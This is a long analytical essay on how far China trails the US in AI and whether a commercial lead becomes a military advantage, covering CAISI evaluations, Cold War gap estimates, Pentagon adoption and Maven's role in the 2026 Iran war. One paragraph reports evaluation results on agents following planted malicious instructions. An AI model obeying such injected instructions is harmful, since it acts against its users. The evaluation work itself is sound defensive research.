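Analysts disagreed widely about how far China lagged the United States after the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the model had disproved the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag and that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The article's headline put the gap at a couple of weeks. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, an essay written days after the release, estimates a lag of at least four months, with a best guess of six. It adds that AI now advances more each month than it used to, so a shorter lag can represent as large a difference in ability as a longer one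 did before.

A test can put Chinese models first. In November the Israeli firm A Security built new web applications with hidden flaws, so that no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five American models tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test left out Anthropic's models, and that every model worked inside A Security's own system. The result is useful to a company choosing a cheap scanner, but it is weak evidence of which country leads.

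Most careful estimates from 2026 put the gap at four to eight months, with the shortest lags in cyber. But officials wouldn't know what to do even with an exact figure, because they can read a small gap as proof that export controls have failed or as a reason to tighten them. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she concludes that the answer depends more on perceived threats than on benchmarks. She argues that people see Chinese strength in other parts of the economy and assume it must soon appear in frontier models.

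### Results that CAISI no longer publishes

CAISI's early assessments also covered propaganda. In December 2025 CAISI reported that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, and 7% when they were in English. Its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such figures.

In a letter of 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, asked Lutnick why (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate", which leaves the administration considerable discretion over publication.

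Khanna's complaint was narrower than later accounts suggest. He quoted CAISI's July work on Kimi K3 and didn't claim that it had stopped publishing altogether. He asked about press reports that someone had blocked CAISI from releasing assessments and that it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He was also worried about its leadership, because one director had lasted four days in April and the next resigned in July after three months.

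In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to the White House. By then the office had been renamed, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", and it still had no permanent head. The halt can't have begun in August, because CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

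There can be good reasons to keep test results secret. A detailed account of which attacks a free model can carry out would help attackers, and publishing what American officials know about a Chinese model would show its developer where to improve it. Neither reason applies well to propaganda scores. If the results become secret, outsiders will find it much harder to notice when an official exaggerates the gap in either direction.

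### What intelligence agencies and the Pentagon add

US intelligence agencies give their public view in the Annual Threat Assessment, which the director of national intelligence presents to Congress. In the 2025 edition, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its armed forces probably planned to use language models to create fake news and support attacks on networks. These judgements concern intentions and possible uses, and the agencies gave no figure for the gap between the two countries.

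The extra intelligence on foreign AI that Trump ordered in June 2026 can help most with what CAISI can't observe. CAISI's charts compare released models, but a company can hold back its best one. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users because of the model's hacking ability, and a Chinese company could do the same or supply a model only to the armed forces. Intelligence agencies also have to find out how many chips a Chinese data centre has and how a military unit uses a model.

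In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study how AI might develop towards AGI, what rivals are doing to get there, and how the department should adopt and control such systems. Its report is due in January 2027. The act also requires a common framework for assessing the models the department uses. Commanders could use the framework to check whether an American system works, but not whether the Chinese equivalent works better.

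### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American analysts made two mistakes when estimating Soviet bomber numbers in the 1950s. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 of the new Bison heavy bombers. By the usual account, the Soviet air force had only about 18 there and flew some of them past twice. Analysts also worked out how many bombers Soviet factories could build and assumed they would build that many. One 1956 estimate was that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it had fewer than 200 that year.

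Congress responded to this "bomber gap" by adding about $900 million to the Air Force's budget, against Eisenhower's wishes. From July 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields with few heavy bombers on them. Eisenhower grew sceptical of the gap, but he couldn't show the public his evidence without revealing the flights.

After Sputnik, analysts made much the same mistake with missiles. In 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was smaller still, and the United States was ahead.

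Correcting the estimate didn't stop the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. In 1967 Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary throughout, said that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. That explanation understates his own department's responsibility, because many of the orders came after satellites had disproved the gap. By then the Air Force, its contractors and many members of Congress wanted the missiles.

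The AI gap is much easier to measure than the missile gap was, because American evaluators can download many of China's best models and test them. But people with a stake in the result can still choose the number that suits them. In the 1950s, Air Force intelligence tended to produce the highest estimates of Soviet bombers, which helped the Air Force's case for more bombers of its own. Today, a company that wants protection from cheap Chinese competitors has a reason to emphasize how close they are, and a minister who wants credit for the lead has a reason to emphasize how large it is. More accurate estimates would help, although in some theoretical models of a race, knowing a rival's exact position can increase the danger.

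The analysts also mistook what a country could build for what it had, which is still an easy mistake to make. A planner repeats it by treating a benchmark, which shows what a model can do in a laboratory, as a measure of the enemy's forces.

### Comparing whole forces

Net assessment compares the whole forces of two sides in a particular kind of war, including their training, supplies, allies and ways of fighting as well as their weapons. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, distrusted simple counts of tanks or missiles because the same force can be strong in one place and weak in another. He also wanted to know how Soviet officers saw the balance. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's new priorities.

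A net assessment of AI might start with a hypothetical war over Taiwan. Analysts would estimate how long each side needs to find a ship, decide to attack it and hit it, and how much of that time AI saves. A model that is eight months ahead would hardly matter if most of the delay comes from moving missiles to their launchers, but it could matter a great deal if the delay comes from sorting thousands of radar and satellite images, provided that the officers doing the sorting have the model and trust it.

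Benchmarks can't show whether armed forces use a model. CAISI has used downloads as a rough measure of adoption, and reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 did. But a military unit can download a model once and copy it to every machine on a closed network, and the count also includes downloads by students, which add nothing to China's defences. The PLA's contract notices are better evidence of military use, though still indirect.

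Benchmarks also leave out military data. A model that handles public scientific papers well may never have been trained on submarine sonar recordings or infrared drone images of damaged tanks. America's combat data is an advantage because China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, but much of that data comes from wars against insurgents and may be a poor guide to fighting a navy.

Evaluators have begun to measure how well models perform under attack. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Attacks that CAISI tailored to each model eventually succeeded, though GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open-weight models and less well than closed American ones.

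These tests used emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office, but an enemy in a war would also jam the links between a drone and its operator, put out decoys to fool its camera, and try to destroy the data centre that runs the model. In the hacking tests, the simulated company network that Kimi K3 broke into had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm.

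## Does a lead in commercial AI become a military advantage?

The eight-month lag that CAISI reported is a gap between two companies' products. Some people expect such a lead to carry over to the armed forces almost automatically. Many scholars think the hard part starts after a military buys the technology, though they give quite different reasons.

### The case that it does

The argument that a commercial lead becomes a military advantage starts with private funding. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $800 million in total to build systems for its needs, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. That is about 0.3% of what American private investors put into AI that year, and it gives the armed forces access to models that others have largely paid for. No defence ministry could fund such research alone. Participants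 in a Harvard debate recorded by the Belfer Center compared this with the way American industry outproduced the Soviet Union.

Frontier models also transfer from one task to another. A model that gets better at reading long documents and writing code improves at thousands of staff jobs at once, whereas a better jet engine improves only jets. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot to list military uses for language models, criticised its answers, and checked which uses an army could build with Microsoft's ordinary cloud services. They concluded that the models' ability to summarise and generate text directly supports many of these uses. An army doesn't need a separate development programme for each of those.

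Finally, software is quick to buy and costs little to copy. The F-35 fighter took about fourteen years to go from development contract to first combat-ready squadron. The Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, had a million users within two months of its launch in December 2025, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*.

Supporters of this view can accept that armies are slow to change. Rival armies are slow too, and if both sides find it equally hard to adopt AI, the side with the better models should still have an advantage. The theories below mostly explain why one side might find it harder than the other.

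### Money and the willingness to reorganise

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argued that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption capacity and applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

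His main example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. British admirals were the best in the world at using battleships, and they saw the carrier mostly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and worked out that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and strike on its own. Carrier warfare was hard to copy even for a rich state, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed.

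In Horowitz's theory, an innovation is hardest to adopt when it threatens what an organisation sees as its main job, or the people who run it. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to sort drone video, was fairly easy to accept because nobody important lost status. Swarms of cheap drones are harder to accept for an air force led by fighter pilots. The US military built the X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it on its own, and then declined to fund it further.

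Horowitz thought that countries with plenty of capital but few recruits, such as Australia and Israel, had strong reasons to adopt AI. He warned that the United States could invent a technology that others used better, as Britain had with the aircraft carrier.

The theory's weak point is measurement. Horowitz himself warned that arguments about an organisation's culture can become circular, because it's hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for international security scholars, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli criticised his use of a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility and thought size was a better measure. The American armed forces and the PLA are both old and very large, so both would do badly on either measure.

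### Why weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argued that rising powers have largely lost the "advantage of backwardness", which scholars used to assume they gained by copying what others had spent heavily to invent. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary Dreadnought. China found it much harder to match American stealth fighters, even though it could buy components on a world market and had help from cyber-espionage.

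Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to copy because their complexity has risen exponentially. A modern fighter has a huge number of interacting parts, and a stolen design doesn't show how engineers found and fixed the faults along the way. In War on the Rocks, they cited software with 5.9 defects per thousand lines. At that rate, a fighter running on millions of lines of code would have thousands of defects. The tolerances are also tiny. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they noted that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

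This theory implies that a lead in weapons is easier to keep than a lead in AI models, because a copied file of model weights works exactly as well as the original, while a copied jet engine may fail. Complexity becomes an obstacle again when engineers try to put a model into a missile or a warship's combat system. A country that already builds good missiles has an advantage at that stage, whoever trained the model, and a commercial AI company can't turn its lead into better missiles by itself.

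Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh each raised objections to the theory in *Correspondence* (2019). Since the original article was published, China has also put several hundred J-20 stealth fighters into service, many of them with Chinese engines, though they haven't been tested against American fighters. A rising power can also counter the leader without copying its best weapon, for example by building missiles that destroy the leader's aircraft on the ground.

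### Engineers matter more than inventors

Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies. In the military version of this argument, which Ding and Dafoe call the industrial dependency hypothesis, such a technology most helps armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Electricity and AI have far more civilian than military uses, so most of the knowledge and skilled people are in civilian firms. An American naval officer complained in the 1890s that most of the sailors and officers who became good at electrical work left the Navy for civilian jobs.

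Ding and Dafoe tested the idea on Britain and Russia. The Russian army paid for electrical research, trained scientists and was the country's biggest buyer of electric power. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers until the First World War cut off supplies. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

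Ding and Dafoe tested whether Russia was simply backward by looking at its submarines, which don't depend on a broad civilian industry in the same way. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best designs were as good as foreign ones, which makes general backwardness a less convincing explanation. But Russian submarines relied on German engines, which weakens the comparison, and one pair of countries can't settle the question.

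On this theory, having the best frontier model matters less than having many engineers who can adapt ordinary models to military work. It also implies that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, if AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s.

That date is probably too late. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time to raise productivity than the one before. Unlike the dynamo, AI can also do some of the work of its own adoption. The Pentagon is testing AI agents that complete parts of the paperwork needed to approve new software (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). But some delays have little to do with engineering. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio because captains at sea didn't want to take orders from shore.

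### Cheap predictions, scarce judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay treat AI as a machine for prediction, meaning that it uses data to fill in missing information. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of the things they use with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore argue that cheaper prediction makes good data and human judgement more valuable. By judgement, they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much.

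Suppose analysts used to find ten possible missile launchers a day, and a new model finds two hundred, each with a probability. Someone now has to decide whether 80% is certain enough to strike a vehicle next to a school, and whether the target is worth one of the few missiles left. The model has made these decisions more frequent but no easier. If the army has too few trained officers to make them, it will waste most of the predictions or approve strikes without thinking.

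Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where the data are good and the goal is clear, as in payroll or ordering spare parts. Where the data are good but the choices are hard, people can use AI predictions to help them decide. Automating a task with a clear goal but poor data, such as shooting down anything that looks like an enemy aircraft, is a tempting mistake. Combat produces poor data because enemies hide, lie and change their methods. Armies that rely on AI will also try to corrupt each other's data, so fighting with AI could be slower and more confused than enthusiasts expect.

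The distinction predates today's AI agents, which can make plans and recommend a course of action. An agent might well give sensible advice on whether to strike the launcher by the school. A tired officer may just accept that advice, which weakens the distinction in practice. But the army still has to decide how much risk to civilians it will accept, and being eight months ahead in AI doesn't settle that.

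### Who gains from AI?

The theories have different implications for China. Horowitz's reasoning suggests that China could gain a great deal if military AI stays close to commercial AI, because commercial technology spreads fast. Gilli and Gilli would expect China to struggle to put AI into complex weapons. For Ding and Dafoe, much depends on whether China's wide industrial use of AI produces enough engineers who can work for the PLA. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument suggests that China's lack of recent combat data could hold it back, as could frightened officers who, if Lim is right, exaggerate how ready their units are.

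The theories also differ on how well placed the United States is. Gilli and Gilli's theory favours it most, because it has long experience of building complex weapons. Ding and Dafoe's theory and Goldfarb and Lindsay's also favour it, because of its AI engineers and combat data. But under Horowitz's theory its size and success are a handicap, because leading armed forces have the most to lose from change.

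None of the four treats having the best model as enough. They disagree about whether countries lack flexible organisations, weapons experience, engineers, or data and judgement, and a country could easily have one of these without the others. The disagreement is also partly about time, since Horowitz was writing about the next couple of decades, while Ding and Dafoe were describing a change that could take forty years.

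### What an eight-month lead is worth in the field

The military value of a lead in AI can depend heavily on how quickly each country adopts new models. Suppose that the follower's best model is always as good as the leader's best model of eight months earlier, and that each country takes some time to field a new model in its armed forces. The leader's forces are then behind the world's best model by the leader's fielding delay, while the follower's forces are behind by eight months plus the follower's fielding delay.

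| Leader's fielding delay | Follower's fielding delay | Leader's forces behind the best model by | Follower's forces behind the best model by | Who is ahead in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months | 18 months | 14 months | Follower, by 4 months |
| 14 months | 6 months | 14 months | 14 months | Neither |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 14 months | Leader, by 8 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 1 month | 14 months | Leader, by 13 months |

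If the commercial lead is *L* months and the fielding delays are *D* for the leader and *F* for the follower, the leader's forces are ahead by *L* + *F* − *D* months. Cutting the leader's delay from 18 months to one gains 17 months, more than twice the commercial lead. The best argument for the Pentagon's 30-day rule is that a leader this slow would gain more from faster procurement than from doubling its companies' lead.

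The leader's advantage also depends on how often its forces replace their models. If the leader fields a model within a month but replaces it only once a year, its forces will be between one and 13 months behind the best model, or seven on average. If the follower's forces stay 14 months behind, the leader's average advantage falls from 13 months to seven.

The example assumes that both armies use their models equally well, which all four theories give reason to doubt. It also treats every month of progress as equally useful to a soldier. Nobody outside China knows the PLA's real fielding delay, since the short deadlines in its tenders don't show when a system was ready.

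### How much the Pentagon uses AI

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said on 22 September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before Trump's second term. By the time he spoke, 1.7 million of its three million staff had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million, or one in six, used generative AI almost every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

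The same week, a top official said the portal had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two figures can't both be right, because a portal can't have more users in one week than it has ever had in total. The total was already almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), so Mazol may have been repeating an old number. If he was, use grew over the summer, but if his number was current, growth had stopped.

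Neither number shows what people do with the models. BGR reported that early users liked GenAI.mil for writing memos, making slides and drafting paperwork for medals, but that some doubted it could do much more. Goldfarb and Lindsay would predict roughly this pattern, since the data for such tasks are good and mistakes are easy to fix. Staff have also built more than 100,000 AI agents on the portal, but that count doesn't show how many do work such as planning convoys and how many were abandoned after a training session. Harper reported that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven that helps with targeting. Office work therefore has many times more users than the system closest to combat.

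The portal also provides a real fielding delay to compare with the hypothetical one. When it opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. The Pentagon announced its ChatGPT deal on 9 February 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff could use the chatbot from 31 August, nearly seven months later. Grok became available the same day, although MeriTalk had described it in February as already on the platform.

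A seven-month wait would use up most of an eight-month lead over a rival that deployed its own models within a month. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pentagon staff had Gemini throughout, and later versions of ChatGPT should arrive faster now that the first is in place. But these tools were only for unclassified work. In September, officials were still planning to extend frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks, where much of the planning for a war would happen.

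### From a working prototype to routine use

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. It had earlier found that the department also lacked guidance on defining what AI projects should achieve and who was accountable for them. The Pentagon agreed but hadn't fixed this by 2023. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, compared how the Army, Navy and Air Force buy AI and argued that the orders of 2026 set deadlines without removing the underlying obstacles.

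The clearest obstacle is the authority to operate, the formal permission that software needs before it can run on a military network. Getting it usually takes three to six months, and sometimes longer, which makes the 30-day rule impossible to meet unless officials change the process. The Army also has to assess each setting separately, because permission to use a system on its office network doesn't cover devices in the field. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive some rules, but only case by case, after a project has run into them.

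Courtney also describes how one service's success doesn't help the others. Suppose the Air Force certifies a model that predicts when aircraft engines will break down, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers don't have to accept the Air Force's results, or even read them. They may have to relabel their own data before they can test the model. If the Air Force bought the model under an ordinary commercial licence, lawyers may also have to check whether the Navy can use it.

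Budgets cause a different delay, because the Pentagon plans its spending roughly two years ahead. A prototype that works today may have no money for regular purchases until long after its trial ends, a gap defence officials call the valley of death. Congress has ordered the department to create "sandboxes", isolated systems where staff can experiment with AI safely. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the law doesn't directly address how a successful experiment moves from the sandbox into regular use.

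Some of this delay has a purpose. Courtney warned that the department's normal tests don't require testers to attack the model, so the department could field AI that performs well until an enemy tries to fool it. Faster approval alone would make that more likely. He proposes matching the checks to the risk. A chatbot for office work would get an automated check within 72 hours, and a tool for logistics or intelligence analysis a 15-day review. Targeting systems would still go through full testing. This seems sensible, although the services would have to give up some control over their own tests, and Courtney expects them to resist.

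Congress ordered a common framework for assessing AI models, but it isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Companies will have released many new models by then. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems might have fewer users and do the most dangerous work.

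### Do AI companies want defence contracts?

A common explanation for slow adoption is that Silicon Valley doesn't want to work with the military. Bowne (2023) tested this in his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, by surveying business decision-makers at AI firms that ranged widely in size, age, location and experience of defence work. He then interviewed some of them to learn the reasons for their answers. His questions covered the speed of contracts, ownership of intellectual property, contact with the people who would use the product, and whether the firms were comfortable with lethal uses.

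Bowne found that the firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite how it buys things. Traditional defence contracts fix the requirements at the start. That suits a truck better than a machine-learning system, because developers often can't tell how well a model will perform until they try it on the customer's data. The firms preferred contracts that they could negotiate and get quickly, and that let both sides change the product as they learned more.

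He recommended greater use of "other transactions", agreements that avoid most federal purchasing rules, and better training for the officials who write contracts. He also called for research into how the Pentagon's budget system affects its appeal to AI firms.

Firms that agree to answer questions about defence contracts may be friendlier to the military than those that don't. Bowne also finished his research in February 2023, before the leading AI developers became major Pentagon suppliers and before Anthropic's dispute over the limits on its models. His results are better evidence about ordinary AI firms than about the few that build frontier models. The Pentagon could itself remove much of the obstacle, at least for ordinary firms.

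### Which tasks need a frontier model?

A frontier model is most useful for work that is difficult, involves many kinds of information and can wait for an answer from a data centre. Examples include writing software, finding flaws in an enemy's network and comparing thousands of intelligence reports. A small lead may matter most in hacking, because a slightly weaker model can fail completely, as Kimi K3 did in the hardest part of the browser tests.

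Many other military tasks need a model that is small, fast or able to run without a network connection. A drone under jamming can't send images to a data centre for analysis, and a submarine on patrol avoids transmitting. Sonar operators need a model trained on sonar recordings. Even some office work doesn't need the best model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department lacks the computing power to put AI into everything and needs models of the right size for each job.

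*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence for small models. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells AI that runs on laptops and other local devices. They further trained a small open-weight OpenAI model on 1.6 million questions and answers that other language models had written from military documents. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of the best models in the world, on four sets of questions about ground combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge.

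They ran each question set at three settings for how long the models reasoned before answering, for twelve comparisons in total. The small model did clearly better in three and clearly worse in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference. FitzGerald and colleagues call this parity, but a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference, and the cyber set had only 142. On battlefield medicine at the highest reasoning setting, the small model made about 70% more errors than GPT-5.

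The tests also favour the small model in some ways. Its training and most of the test questions drew on the same kinds of military publications, though the company removed close matches. Answering a question about a manual is easier than planning an operation with incomplete information. The results support the narrower conclusion that specialised training can make up for much of a frontier model's advantage on questions about established military practice.

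For those tasks, an eight-month lead at the frontier gives little advantage. The small model still depended on commercial research, since OpenAI had trained the original. But a PLA unit with its own manuals and enough computing power could adapt the same published model.

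## What has AI shown so far in war and cyber operations?

American forces first used a frontier model in a large war when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Ukraine has used drones with much simpler AI for longer. American agencies have also begun using frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

### Maven and the war on Iran

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, has grown into the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines more than 150 sources of data into one picture for commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Software scans satellite images for possible targets. For each one, Maven compares the available weapons and offers a commander several options, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Lawyers, imagery specialists and commanders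 then review the target, and a commander must approve the strike before a crew launches anything.

During the war Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which lets officers question the system in ordinary language. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets before the attack, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system also analysed the results of strikes. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, kept using Claude although Trump had banned government use of Anthropic's products hours before the bombing began.

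The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) put this at more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. That fits an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

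It is unclear how much of this pace came from AI. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets, but the Washington Post's sources spoke of hundreds. American planners had also been studying Iranian bases for decades, and the number of strikes depends in part on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. The best evidence that it saved time comes from officials involved in a Pentagon investigation, who told reporters that Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

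The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders, but his son succeeded him and Iran kept fighting. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the war, but by late November talks had stalled and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). In early December Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, until the United States met seven conditions. Oil cost over 30% more than before the war, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump maintained that he didn't need a deal because an American naval blockade, which had turned back 163 ships by then, was choking Iran's economy. If the blockade does force Iran to give way, that result will be largely due to a centuries-old method of war.

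*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July the head of Central Command was telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven's defenders can fairly answer that its job is to help hit targets, and that Trump and his advisers chose the war's aims. But governments promise in official documents that AI will bring security, and a commander who has hit nearly every designated target while the enemy still closes the strait has not yet achieved it. The United States had the same problem in Vietnam, when targeting was slower.

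### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian officials gave death tolls ranging from 168 to 180. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who objected that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed such figures. A United Nations fact-finding mission later put the toll above 150.

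The simplest explanation for the strike is outdated target data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Walls separated the two by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Online maps labelled the building as a school, but the military's target data still classified it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and planners loaded that entry into Maven with the others.

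One American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Press accounts also mention ignored warnings, but the people choosing targets in 2026 may never have seen the analyst's note.

The dispute about AI concerns what Maven's users expected of it. Officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and assumed it would flag stale or contradictory intelligence. The officials didn't know why staff assumed this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as designed while its users believe it does more. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target,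 which might have saved the school had it existed earlier. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies.

Two decisions by officials made the mistake harder to catch. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to check targets. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving Central Command with one specialist instead of ten. None of these specialists reviewed Minab. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine.

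Armies also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the targeters had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. AI can make such mistakes more frequent. If 1% of the entries in a target database are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit about one wrong place a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about ten, even if it checks each target just as carefully. If it has less time for each check, the number will probably be higher. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that these mistakes often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up the mistakes.

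A preliminary inquiry in March found the United States responsible and blamed outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. Hegseth then announced a full investigation under a general from outside Central Command. In September, officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon still hadn't released it in late November. Most of what outsiders know about its findings therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may want to shift blame towards a contractor or towards Hegseth's cuts. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

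*Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's image recognition had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces began using it in December 2017 (Shabibi, 2026). Supporters of AI targeting often argue that it will spare civilians by making strikes more accurate. Reported civilian harm in Somalia went up, but this doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the government keeps secret which strikes used it, and Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier in 2017. Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The survivor said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

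The strongest public evidence on Maven concerns its speed, and there is very little on its accuracy. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating seven newer projects, called the Pace-Setting Projects, and has made no statement on their progress.

### Drones in Ukraine

The AI in Ukraine's drones is far smaller than Claude, and most of it is used for terminal guidance. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, but Russian jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, where the drone is low and close to the enemy. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks the target while the link still works, and software on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the way.

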